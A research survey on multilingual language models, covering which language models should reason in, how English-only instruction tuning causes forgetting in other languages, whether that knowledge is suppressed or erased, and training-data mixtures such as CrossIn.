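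Under the right conditions, a language bonus can cause little loss of accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early example, which DeepSeek added because its model mixed languages during reinforcement learning. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the bonus kept the language stable with no clear loss in mathematics and a slight loss in programming. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that its trained models gave correct answers in the right language more often than the original models gave correct answers in any language. This is an improvement for users, but it doesn't show that the trade-off between language and accuracy is gone, because the same training might have produced even more correct answers with English reasoning.

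Language can affect token use as well as accuracy. In the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested, Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English. The Qwen model used fewer tokens than before because its reasoning became much shorter, but OpenAI's model used 1.6 times as many as before.

### Does the language matter if the answer is right?

Translating a question into English can help a model reason, but most questions seem not to need it. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) attributes most of the gap between languages to failures to understand the question. Its method adds an English translation to the reasoning only when a detector finds such a failure. This raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0% while translating about a fifth of the questions. Translating all of them raised it to 89.4%.

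Reasoning in English can help more than using a larger model. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, a 7-billion-parameter model reasoning in English did better than a 32-billion-parameter model reasoning in another language. But this advantage may shrink as models improve. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, finds that frontier models depend less on reasoning in English than open-weight models do.

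However, reasoning in English may introduce errors of its own. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to examine a model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems. It attributed 77% of the errors in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones to translation into English. English reasoning was still more accurate overall, and it is unclear whether the model would have avoided these errors in the original language. In the *Long Chain-of-Thought* study, conceptual mistakes made up 14% of the model's errors in Telugu when it reasoned in English, and 28% when it reasoned in Telugu.

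The cultural argument for native-language reasoning has less support than we might expect. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained a model to reason in Japanese, and it did worse than the baseline models on tests of Japanese culture. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) compared questions about mythology in English and in each culture's own language. English worked better for Greek and Egyptian mythology, while the local language had a slight advantage for Chinese and Finnish. The study attributes this to the language in which people have documented each tradition. It varied the language of the questions, not the language of the reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about native-language reasoning.

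Reasoning in the user's language doesn't necessarily improve a model's answers, even when the source documents are in that language. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had a model answer questions from German documents and found that forcing it to reason in German worked no better than letting it reason in English, as it usually did.

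Readability is a stronger argument for reasoning in the user's language. A user who can't read the reasoning can't find the step where it went wrong, which matters most when the answer is hard to check any other way. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, therefore trained its model to reason in the user's language. But readable reasoning helps only if the model relies on it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors. They found that models relied on it more in other languages than in English, but that larger models relied on it less.

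*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests letting the model reason in any language and then having it write a short explanation in the user's language. This compromise would keep most of the accuracy and give users something they can read. But a user who sees only the explanation can't tell whether it leaves out the step where the reasoning failed.

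## How much is forgotten, and which kinds of knowledge?

In English tests, instruction tuning typically makes a model lose the correct answers to 7% to 13% of the questions and gain roughly as many new ones. Harmon and colleagues found this by comparing each answer before and after training. No study seems to have done the same count in other languages after English-only tuning, so the evidence there is less direct.

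### Large losses behind a steady average

In October 2025, Harmon and colleagues reported on nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 public benchmarks. Nine of the models were instruction-tuned versions of base models from Alibaba and Meta. The table gives the results for five of them, as percentages of questions after the correction for guessing:

| Base model | All forgotten | All gained | Culture forgotten | Knowledge forgotten | Maths forgotten | Maths gained |
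|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 23.4 | 6.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 19.3 |

Llama lost 10.8% and gained 11.4%. An average score would have moved by less than a point and suggested that almost nothing had happened.

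Larger models forgot less overall. The other four models, which Alibaba had specialised in programming before instruction tuning, show the same trend, with forgetting falling from 13.0% at 3 billion parameters to 8.4% at 32 billion. The gap between small and large models is wider in relative terms because larger models start with more knowledge. The 3B model in the table lost about 17% of its initial knowledge and the 32B model about 9%. But the peak rates of forgetting in culture and knowledge did not fall with size, and the 14B model forgot the most in the knowledge group.

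Some of these changes are noise, since the models sampled their answers at random. The 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 offers a rough estimate of how much, because its final stage of training seems to have barely changed it. It shows 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains, far below the figures in the table, though smaller models may be noisier.

A more serious problem is that the base and tuned models received different prompts. The base models saw a few solved examples first, to teach them the answer format, while the tuned models saw none. On MMLU, the base models also answered directly, while the tuned models wrote out their reasoning. Seven of the nine mathematics tests come from MMLU, so part of the large gain in mathematics probably comes from letting the model work through the problem. Harmon and colleagues think the gains mostly reflect better use of existing knowledge.

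### What "culture" and "knowledge" mean here

The culture group contains just two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so it may be less relevant to other languages than its name implies. The knowledge group combines general-knowledge questions with a reading test and a test of counting objects. History, geography, law and world religions are in a separate liberal arts group. Forgetting in that group was only 5% to 9% for the models in the table, and it fell with size in the Qwen models.

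The team also grouped tests partly by their patterns of forgetting and improvement. Grouping by outcome makes the differences between groups look larger than if the groups had been chosen in advance. The results show that some abilities suffer much more than others, but they are weak evidence that instruction tuning is especially bad for cultural knowledge.

The breadth of the training data may matter more than the subject of the questions. Two reasoning models started from the same instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. OpenThinker3, trained on a mixture of subjects, forgot 8.4%, while NVIDIA's code-reasoning model forgot 17.7%. Part of the 17.7% comes from the answer-format problem described earlier.

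### Does averaging two models bring the answers back?

Model merging is a cheap way to try to recover lost abilities. It averages the weights from before and after training:

θ_merged = α θ_before + (1 − α) θ_after

Harmon and colleagues tried merging on three 7-billion-parameter models, and it did not reliably help. OpenThinker improved slightly, Alibaba's programming model got worse, and the merged OpenThinker3 often repeated words without answering. The team suspects that the weights had moved too far apart, or that two models are too few to average.

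Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, had better results merging five models. They continued pretraining Google's Gemma-3-4B separately on five language families, then averaged the resulting models. The merged model scored 71.1% on reading comprehension, compared with 69.9% for the original. However, the separate models averaged 69.6% in their own languages, so they had forgotten little that merging could restore. Merging also lost about 60% of their improvement in predicting text in those languages, as measured by perplexity. The models were trained on raw text, which may have different effects from instruction tuning.

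### The missing count in other languages

All 12 of Harmon and colleagues' benchmarks are in English. The closest they come to testing another language is a subtest on spotting translation errors. Their results don't show whether a model that keeps a fact in English also keeps it in Vietnamese.

A simple, direct test would be to tune a base model on English instructions, ask it the same questions in several languages before and after, and count how many it no longer answers correctly in each language. The prompts would stay the same, and the untuned model would be tested twice to measure the noise. Comparing the results with those of a second model tuned on translations of the same data would show how much of the loss came from using English. Dhaliwal and colleagues had much of this setup in their 220 runs, but they measured only average accuracy on mathematics and API calling.

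The closest available measurements are of net changes. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, an audit of Qwen3, found that English-only SFT lowered the share of single attempts with a correct, finished answer in the requested language by an average of 5.7 points across the five non-English languages. Before this training, the model almost never reasoned in Spanish, French or Arabic, so nearly all of the drop must come from Chinese and Russian, which fell by an average of about 14 points. Some of the drop comes from unfinished responses rather than lost knowledge.

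The Chinese case study by Gao and colleagues tests factual knowledge more directly. Factual scores fell more after English-only tuning than after multilingual tuning. They saw no such drop on tests of basic language abilities, so general difficulty with the test format is unlikely to explain the result. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to refuse harmful requests. In low-resource languages, the model's answers stayed correct more reliably after training on a balanced mixture than after English-only training.

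The widest coverage is for grammar. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared base and post-trained models from six families in 101 languages. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ in one word ending, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The averages below are for the largest model in each family, and the last column, calculated from them, is the share of the base models' margin above 50% that disappeared:

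| Amount of web text in the language | Base | Post-trained | Points lost | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (7 languages) | 97.9 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 7% |
| High (38) | 93.9 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 9% |
| Medium (20) | 83.2 | 79.0 | 4.2 | 13% |
| Low or none (36) | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 18% |

The languages with the least text had the smallest raw loss, but the base models were also closest to guessing in them. These languages lost the largest share of the base models' performance above guessing.

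This still doesn't show that English data was responsible, because the developers have not released their training data. The loss also varied a lot between developers. Average accuracy across the 101 languages fell from 85.6% to 76.1% for Google's Gemma 4, but only from 83.5% to 82.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The test format may account for some of the measured loss, since the post-trained models received the sentences inside a chat template and the base models received them as plain text. When the researchers asked the models which sentence was correct, average accuracy was almost the same before post-training (70.1%) and after it (69.6%).

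Standard English benchmarks can miss this kind of forgetting. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further on a mixture of legal and general data. The model's score on a hard English knowledge test rose by 0.4%, while its results on multilingual tests fell by 16.4% relative to their starting level. The study compared subjects and training methods, not the languages of the training data, so it is unclear whether English was the cause.

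### Translation: more data, more forgetting

Translation offers better-controlled evidence because researchers can train a model on some language pairs and test it on others. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, did this with five models ranging from 175 million to 8 billion parameters. Every training example paired English with another language.

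One experiment isolated the effect of data volume by training on samples of different sizes from a single dataset covering Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, translation quality hardly changed for most of the untrained pairs. With 120,000 it began to fall, especially for translation into Indonesian, which was not in the training data. With 1.2 million the forgetting was severe.

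Liu and Niehues also compared models of different sizes within the same family. On the full dataset of 54 million sentence pairs, the larger versions of both Meta's M2M translation models and Qwen2.5 forgot less. Liu and Niehues conclude that forgetting depends on the amount of data relative to the size of the model. The experiments support a role for both factors, but they don't establish a safe ratio, and 120,000 sentences might be harmless for a much larger model.

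Forgetting also depends on how the model is told which language to produce. M2M uses a special token for each language, while Qwen follows an instruction in words. When the team trained the smallest Qwen model with M2M's tokens, its score for translating into untrained languages fell from 64.0 to 60.9 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. When they trained it with instructions in words, the score rose to 65.3.

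Some of what the study calls forgetting is the model answering in the wrong language. A model trained to translate German into English and English into Czech has only seen German translated into English, so when asked to translate German into Czech, it may write English. After Llama-3-8B was trained on about 117,000 sentence pairs of this kind, the share of its output in the right language fell from 85% to 22% for language pairs that were not in the training data, and its COMET score fell from 63.8 to 57.2. Writing the training instructions in the target language largely prevented this. The share then fell only to 82%, and COMET rose to 70.9.

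### LoRA is not a reliable protection

Liu and Niehues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and the two models forgot roughly the same amount, even though LoRA leaves the original weights fixed. An earlier study by Dan Biderman and colleagues had found less forgetting with LoRA in programming and mathematics. Liu and Niehues suggest that translation requires a smaller change than those subjects do, because the models can already translate well.

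LoRA can even do worse. Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, trained a small model on 52 languages, one after another. The task was slot filling, which means marking the details in a spoken command, such as the time in a request to set an alarm. They compared several ways of sharing weights between languages and measured performance with F1, which combines how many of the details the model finds with how many of its marks are right:

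| Training method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All languages at once, full fine-tuning | 75.0 |
| All languages at once, one LoRA adapter | 73.8–74.2 |
| One after another, full fine-tuning | 66.2 |
| One after another, one shared LoRA adapter | 60.2–61.3 |
| A separate LoRA adapter for each language | 72.1–73.2 |

The shared adapter works almost as well as full fine-tuning when it is trained on all the languages together, so it has enough capacity for the task. It falls behind only when it is trained on them one after another, and making it eight times larger did not help. Separate adapters avoid this problem almost by design, because training on Thai never changes the adapter for German. But even the smallest set of 52 adapters has as many trainable parameters as the whole original model.

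Khelli and colleagues found that languages in non-Latin scripts were the most vulnerable to forgetting, and that training on Chinese or Japanese caused the largest drops in the languages learned before them. They suspect that training on one Latin-script language helps preserve the others because they share more word fragments. The model is a small text classifier from an earlier generation, and English was one of 52 languages, so the study is better evidence about sharing weights between languages than about English instruction data.

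Training in other languages can also harm larger chat models. *CroCo* (2026) reports that SFT on translated data lowered scores in nearly all the languages tested, by up to 11.3 points in Italian. But after Kirouane and Petrocheilos taught models to reason in Greek, general ability stayed flat in two model families, apart from a 3.2-point loss in Greek for OpenAI's model.

### Aligning languages during training

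Liu and Niehues also tried to prevent forgetting by adding a second training objective. One version, a contrastive loss, rewards the model for representing a sentence and its translation similarly and unrelated sentences differently. This is meant to separate a sentence's meaning from its language, so that German input no longer automatically leads to English output.

Alignment worked for new combinations of trained languages. In the smallest M2M model, ordinary fine-tuning had lowered COMET from 60.5 to 53.0 on these pairs, and alignment turned the loss into a gain. In the 615-million-parameter version, it added only 0.8 to 1.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Alignment helped much less with languages missing from the training data. The M2M models still lost more than 10 points when translating into Indonesian, and Llama gained just 0.7 points over ordinary LoRA when translating into untrained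 languages. Alignment therefore seems to correct a fault introduced by training more than it protects languages left out of the training data.

### Does instruction tuning make answers less consistent?

If instruction tuning removes facts in some languages but not others, a model's answers should agree less across languages after it. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (July 2025), Ai, Ihsani and Kan compared several models with and without instruction tuning. They took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages. They used a version of RankC to measure how much the model's top five completions changed.

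Instruction tuning made little difference to consistency. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was no more consistent than its base model, and mT0, a tuned version of Google's mT5, was slightly more consistent than mT5. Training that explicitly matched words across languages, or mixed languages within a sentence, improved consistency much more.

This is some evidence against a general collapse of consistency, but it doesn't settle the question about English data, because both tuned models had trained on instructions in several languages. The expected answers were also in English, so the main test could not detect whether a model had lost the ability to produce a fact in Tamil. A model that forgot the same facts in every language could also remain just as consistent.

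### Refusals can weaken in one language and not another

A model can also lose some of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tuned six small instruction-tuned models on 1,000 harmless examples, in English and translated into eight other languages, then tested them with 440 harmful requests in both English and the tuning language. Google's Gemma-3-4B hardly changed in English after English tuning, but after Portuguese tuning it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Other models became more cautious in some languages. Scores on a short general-knowledge test did not reliably track these changes, so a developer who checks only general ability could miss them.

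Hawkins and colleagues tested the English-tuned models only in English. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model, in more languages. After tuning on harmless data in English, Korean and Chinese, an automatic classifier flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, with no clear change in English. In smaller runs on English, Korean or Chinese alone, the Korean figure rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. English-only tuning can therefore weaken safety in a language that the developer did not use in tuning or testing.

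The classifier overstated the problem, however. Three native Korean speakers read answers from one of the runs without knowing which model had written them, and found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the classifier's 14.1. One of the authors, also reading blind, found no clear rise. The classifier also flagged more of the tuned model's answers to harmless questions, so part of the increase it measured was probably due to a change in style.

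## Is the knowledge erased, or does the model stop expressing it?

When a model gets a Vietnamese question wrong after English tuning, the fact may be gone from its weights, or the model may still hold it but give a different answer. This matters because a little further training can often restore a suppressed ability, while the model has to learn an erased one again. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for drops in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. The evidence on languages suggests that suppression comes first and real loss follows if training goes on long enough, but no study seems to have tested this directly in a large model tuned on English instructions.

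### A small model stops writing French, then loses it

In November 2026, Luo and colleagues measured the two processes separately. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on web documents in English and French. They machine-translated every sentence and chose at random which version to keep, so documents switched between the two languages. After 100,000 weight updates, they trained the model for another 100,000 on English documents only.

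They measured three things along the way:

1. **Output.** The model wrote 1,024 short passages from scratch, and a simple classifier identified the language of each sentence.
2. **Internal representation.** The model read French sentences, then the same sentences with every word shuffled except the first and last. A model that can process French should represent the two versions differently. If they become more alike, it is losing the ability to tell a sentence from a jumble.
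3. **Prediction.** The model read part of a passage and predicted the first token of the next sentence. The most informative case was a French passage followed by an English sentence, which tests whether the model can still use the French it reads without having to write any.

The model's French output dropped sharply well before step 100, and its predictions of French sentences also worsened early. But its representations of French began to degrade only after about step 100, and its ability to use French context also declined more slowly. In a control test, the team replaced the context with sentences from unrelated passages. At first, relevant French context helped as much as relevant English context did. Once the representations began to degrade, French context stopped helping, and by the end the model was almost at the level of one that had never seen French.

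The team also resumed bilingual training from copies of the model saved at different steps. The copy from step 100 recovered its original level of French almost immediately. Copies from step 1,000 onward took much longer, nearly as long as a model trained only on English.

The same sequence appeared with English and Turkish, whose grammars have much less in common. It also appeared when the team tuned the bilingual models on French or Turkish alone, though then English disappeared. The effect therefore comes from leaving a language out of tuning and isn't specific to English.

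### Why suppression is faster than loss

The explanation depends on whether successive updates push a weight in the same direction. Training on English-only text consistently favours English output, so the updates that make French output less likely add up. Luo and colleagues attribute the later loss of representations to random differences between batches, and updates caused by those differences partly cancel.

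Their optimizer, Adam, scales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, however large the gradient is. After t steps, a weight has moved by about:

steady pushes: ηt

random pushes: η√t

After 100 random pushes, for example, a weight is typically only about 10 steps' worth from where it started. The time needed to move a given distance d is therefore:

steady pushes: t ≈ d/η

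random pushes: t ≈ (d/η)²

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.0001, and that a movement of 0.01 is enough either to suppress French output or to damage the representation of French. (The numbers are invented, and the two distances need not be equal.) Suppression, through steady movement, then takes 100 steps, and damage, through random drift, takes 10,000. Halving η doubles the time to suppression to 200 steps and quadruples the time to damage to 40,000. A developer who halves the learning rate and trains for twice as many steps gets the same steady movement with about 29% less random drift.

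Luo and colleagues tested this on their artificial grammar, where fine-tuning left out some of the rules. Across three learning rates η, the time it took to suppress the rules scaled with 1/η, and the time it took to lose their representations scaled with 1/η². They also changed the training loss to stop pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Suppression levelled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. A penalty that kept the weights near their pretrained values could prevent the decay, which also fits the explanation.

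The team did not test the scaling on the bilingual model, so applying it to real languages is an extrapolation. The two stages were orders of magnitude apart in the grammar but closer together in the bilingual model, where French output fell before step 100 and relearning was already slow by step 1,000.

Larger differences make the step counts hard to apply to a chatbot. The model is about 200 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model, and it trained on plain text, with no instructions or answers. Its English-only phase was as long as its pretraining, whereas instruction tuning is usually far shorter. The team also fine-tuned two code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use only certain formatting styles, and saw a similar separation in only some cases. The order of events may well be the same in larger models, but the step counts will probably differ.

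### Facts that disappear and come back

Learning new facts can also hide old ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. They then trained it on facts about new people, with answers drawn from the same part of the vocabulary as the answers in set B. Recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw set A again, and then slowly declined.

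The collapse happens because the facts share part of their internal representation. Training on the new people moves all the old representations in the same direction, toward the answers that are common in the new data. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model ranks the new answers above the old ones. When the team subtracted this common shift, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. The later erosion came from changes specific to each fact, which this correction does not undo.

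English-only tuning could hide answers in other languages in a similar way, since English answers also use only part of the vocabulary. This is an inference, because Palit and colleagues studied facts, not languages. The recovery may not carry over to languages either, since the model in Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar experiment kept getting worse, as fine-tuning continued, at predicting text that used the omitted rules.

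### Answers that get lost in the last layers

Researchers can also look for an unexpressed answer inside a model. One technique, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to its internal state after an intermediate layer. This shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Meta's Llama 2 7B and the smaller BLOOM-560M. When they asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers pointed to "Ottawa" in English, but its final answer was the Chinese word for Toronto. On average, the correct answer began to rise in the ranking around layer 12 of 32, both in English and in the language of the question. After layer 28, the English word fell while the word in the question's language kept rising. When the final answer was wrong, the correct one had typically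 also risen in the middle layers, but a wrong word overtook it near the end.

The team then bypassed the last layers with a simple linear function, fitted for each language on facts the model already answered correctly:

h_final ≈ W h_n + b

Here h_n is the internal state at a late layer n, and h_final is the state that the model turns into a word. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The additional correct answers must have been available before the last layers, because the linear function used only h_n. The gains amount to only about 15% of the errors in each model. The remaining errors could reflect facts the models did not know or answers a linear function could not recover.

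In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that most errors arose earlier. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on facts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it answered only 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the right answer appeared in English around layer 21 but was lost in later layers. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never reached the top of the ranking.

Some of those may be facts that the model has not stored in any language, but others were recoverable. The team averaged the model's internal states on prompts that included five solved examples, then added this average to its state when it answered without examples. The model then found the English answer more often. This change, together with a second adjustment that strengthened translation, raised accuracy by 19 points on average without changing any weights. The model had evidently stored many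 facts that it failed to retrieve when questioned in Korean or Japanese.

Loss at the final step seems more common when the model doesn't have to recall a fact. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li et al., 2025) tested two instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on translating single words in 108 language pairs. It counted how often a model had the right concept at an earlier layer, in any language but the source, and still gave a wrong final answer. Such cases made up more than half of the errors in 65% of the pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1, and were especially common when the target was a low-resource language. The measure is generous, because it counts a correct word at any of several layers and in any of 35 languages as having the concept.

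None of these three studies compares a model before and after English tuning, so they show where answers get lost but not whether the tuning caused the loss.

### Retraining the final layers brings French back

Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, do make that comparison. They tuned four base models on general-knowledge questions in English, then asked them questions in French and five other languages. They counted correct answers in either English or the language of the question, leaving out questions whose answer is the same in both. For French, their measure is:

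CoCo-CoLa ratio = correct in French / (correct in French + correct in English)

They then retrained only the later layers of the English-tuned models on French questions. The table gives the ratio as a percentage:

| Model | Tuned on English | Later layers retrained on French | Tuned fully on French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.5 | 78.7 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.7 | 81.2 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
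| Gemma-3-4B | 19.2 | 90.0 | 90.1 |

The English-tuned Gemma answered 65.2% of the French questions correctly, slightly more than the French-tuned version (63.2%). But only about 12.5% of its answers were both correct and in French, compared with 57% for the French-tuned version. A test that accepted only French answers would therefore make the English-tuned model appear to know far less.

However, English tuning did not take away French answers that the base model used to give. The base model answered 18.7% of the questions correctly and gave about half of those answers in French, so it answered roughly 9.5% of the questions correctly in French. Tuning taught it to answer many more questions, but mostly in English. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model has knowledge it does not express than that it lost an ability.

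The French training can't have supplied the missing facts, because the training and test questions did not require any of the same knowledge. Even when Rahmati and colleagues retrained the later layers on a mixture with only 200 examples per language, the average ratio across six languages reached 78% to 87%, depending on the model.

The "later layers" make up a large part of each model, with six of 16 layers in the smallest Llama and about half of the layers in the two larger ones. In the smallest model, retraining the earlier layers instead raised the French ratio to only about 50%. In Gemma, retraining the earlier layers worked almost as well for some languages, with 93% for Hindi compared with 96% for the later layers. So in at least some models, the choice of output language is not confined to the last layers. The study used a single random seed. It also tested only Indo-European languages,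 and the repair may be harder for a language such as Vietnamese.

### Shared grammar circuits survive instruction tuning

If instruction tuning erased a lot of what languages share, we might expect the parts of the model that handle grammar in several languages to diverge. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (August 2026), Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues tested this on verb endings, such as the change from "I speak" to "he speaks".

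They studied attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. They ran a model on two prompts that differed in the pronoun, copied the output of one head from one run into the other, and measured how far this restored the right verb form. Repeating this for every head produced a map of the heads that matter in each language. Among languages that mark the subject on the verb, the average correlation between the maps was 0.59.

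The team then compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, in a smaller set of languages. The similarity between languages rose in some models and fell in others, but only slightly. This fits Chen and Jumelet's finding that models, when asked directly, judged grammar about as well after post-training as before.

The result is weaker evidence of preserved knowledge than it may seem. Gidi and colleagues compared languages with one another within each model, so if tuning changed the circuits for Spanish and Polish in the same way, the circuits would remain just as similar to each other. They also analysed only verbs that the model conjugated correctly, which excludes any forms it had forgotten. They did not control the language of the instruction data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of English-only tuning.

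### Which tests distinguish suppression from erasure?

Relearning speed is the most practical test because it measures how much work the model takes to repair. If training on a few examples restores many facts not among them, the knowledge was still there. The right baseline is a model that knows English but never learned the other language. Luo and colleagues found that even this model learned French faster than one starting from random weights, so fast learning alone doesn't prove that a model remembered any French.

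Slow relearning does not prove erasure either. In one run on the artificial grammar, relearning began to slow while the representations were still almost intact. Continued fine-tuning had made the unused rules less and less probable, and reversing that took more steps.

A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from the model's internal state, can separate these cases. In the grammar experiments, researchers trained the probe only on rules that remained in use, then tested it on the rules that fine-tuning had left out. High accuracy meant that the model still represented both kinds of rule in the same way. But a probe can detect information that the model no longer uses, so a second test should check whether the model's predictions depend on that information, as the test with French context did. The logit lens, by contrast, can miss information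 that the model stores in a form the output step can't read.

Prompting in another language is the test that takes the least effort, but its results are easy to misread. If a model fails a question in Vietnamese but answers it correctly in English, it stores the fact in some form. But Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that models often learn a fact separately in each language, so the English version could remain after the Vietnamese one is lost. Keeping the question in Vietnamese and accepting an answer in English is more informative. A correct answer then shows that the model could still interpret the question and retrieve the fact, so the failure was in expressing it in Vietnamese.

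A failed prompt is weaker evidence of whether the model still has the knowledge. When Luo and colleagues gave their model text containing the unused grammar rules, it interpreted them correctly but almost always continued with the rules it had been training on. Similarly, a model that replies in English to a Vietnamese prompt may still have most of its knowledge of Vietnamese.

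## Can a different mix of training data keep both accuracy and consistency?

Adding even a few hundred examples in other languages usually improves a model's answers in those languages and has little effect on its English. It is less certain that this makes answers more consistent across languages, because most studies of data mixtures measured only accuracy and the language of the answer. *CrossIn*, the main exception, also measured consistency.

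### Mixing languages within a single example

Lin and colleagues had found that models tuned on Platypus were usually more accurate but less consistent than models tuned on Alpaca, so they combined the two datasets. They kept Platypus in English because its mathematics and code are hard to translate. Alpaca's everyday instructions are easier to translate, and a translation engine produced Chinese, Spanish and Vietnamese versions of all 52,000 examples.

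The full method, which they call CrossIn, works as follows:

1. Start with all of Platypus in English.
2. Pick a random example from Alpaca.
3. Draw one of the four languages at random for the instruction, and one for the answer.
4. Add the example to the training data in those languages.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are enough mixed examples, then tune the base model on everything together.

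Two simpler variants always keep either the instruction or the answer in English. This is how one Alpaca example looks in each variant:

| Variant | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Explain what a "food desert" is… | A "food desert" is an area with… |
| English to any | Explain what a "food desert" is… | "食物沙漠"是一个… |
| Any to English | 解释什么是"食物沙漠"… | A "food desert" is an area with… |
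| Any to any | 解释什么是"食物沙漠"… | Un "desierto alimentario" es un área… |

The results below are AC3 scores, which combine accuracy and consistency:

| Base model and test | Alpaca only | Platypus only | English to any | Any to English | Any to any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Cross-XQuAD | 45.5 | 58.2 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2B, Cross-MMLU | 45.0 | 32.7 | 41.0 | 48.1 | 44.1 |
| Gemma-2B, Cross-LogiQA | 39.2 | 41.3 | 38.6 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
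| Mistral-7B, Cross-XQuAD | 57.2 | 43.0 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Cross-MMLU | 39.5 | 26.5 | 41.2 | 40.1 | 41.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Cross-LogiQA | 34.7 | 36.8 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 48.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Cross-XQuAD | 82.7 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Cross-MMLU | 46.3 | 40.5 | 46.5 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Cross-LogiQA | 41.2 | 52.0 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 55.2 |

Mistral gained the most. Compared with Platypus alone, the any-to-any variant raised its AC3 from 43.0 to 72.9 on Cross-XQuAD, from 26.5 to 41.7 on Cross-MMLU and from 36.8 to 48.6 on Cross-LogiQA.

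On Cross-XQuAD, much of that gain comes from higher accuracy. Mistral's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 78.6%, and its consistency from 33.2% to 67.9%. Even if errors in different languages were independent, the higher accuracy would have raised consistency by about 25 points, or nearly three-quarters of the increase. On the other two tests, accuracy rose by only 1 to 2 points, while consistency rose by 22 points on Cross-MMLU and 18.5 on Cross-LogiQA. Those results are closer to the method's goal of keeping the accuracy of Platypus and recovering the lost consistency.

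The stronger LLaMA-3 gained much less. Its Cross-MMLU score rose only from 40.5 to 40.7, while training on Alpaca alone gave 46.3. The English-to-any variant reached 46.5, but with only 150 questions per language, the differences between variants could easily be due to chance.

For Mistral, about 5,000 mixed examples were enough, and adding more made little difference. Adding exercises in translating the instructions did not help either. Lin and colleagues suggest these exercises were too simple and that the tests depend more on understanding and reasoning.

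### What caused the improvement?

The main table has no run with Platypus plus English Alpaca, so it can't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of adding data. English Alpaca on its own usually gave higher consistency than Platypus, so adding it to Platypus might have recovered some of the consistency without any Chinese or Spanish data.

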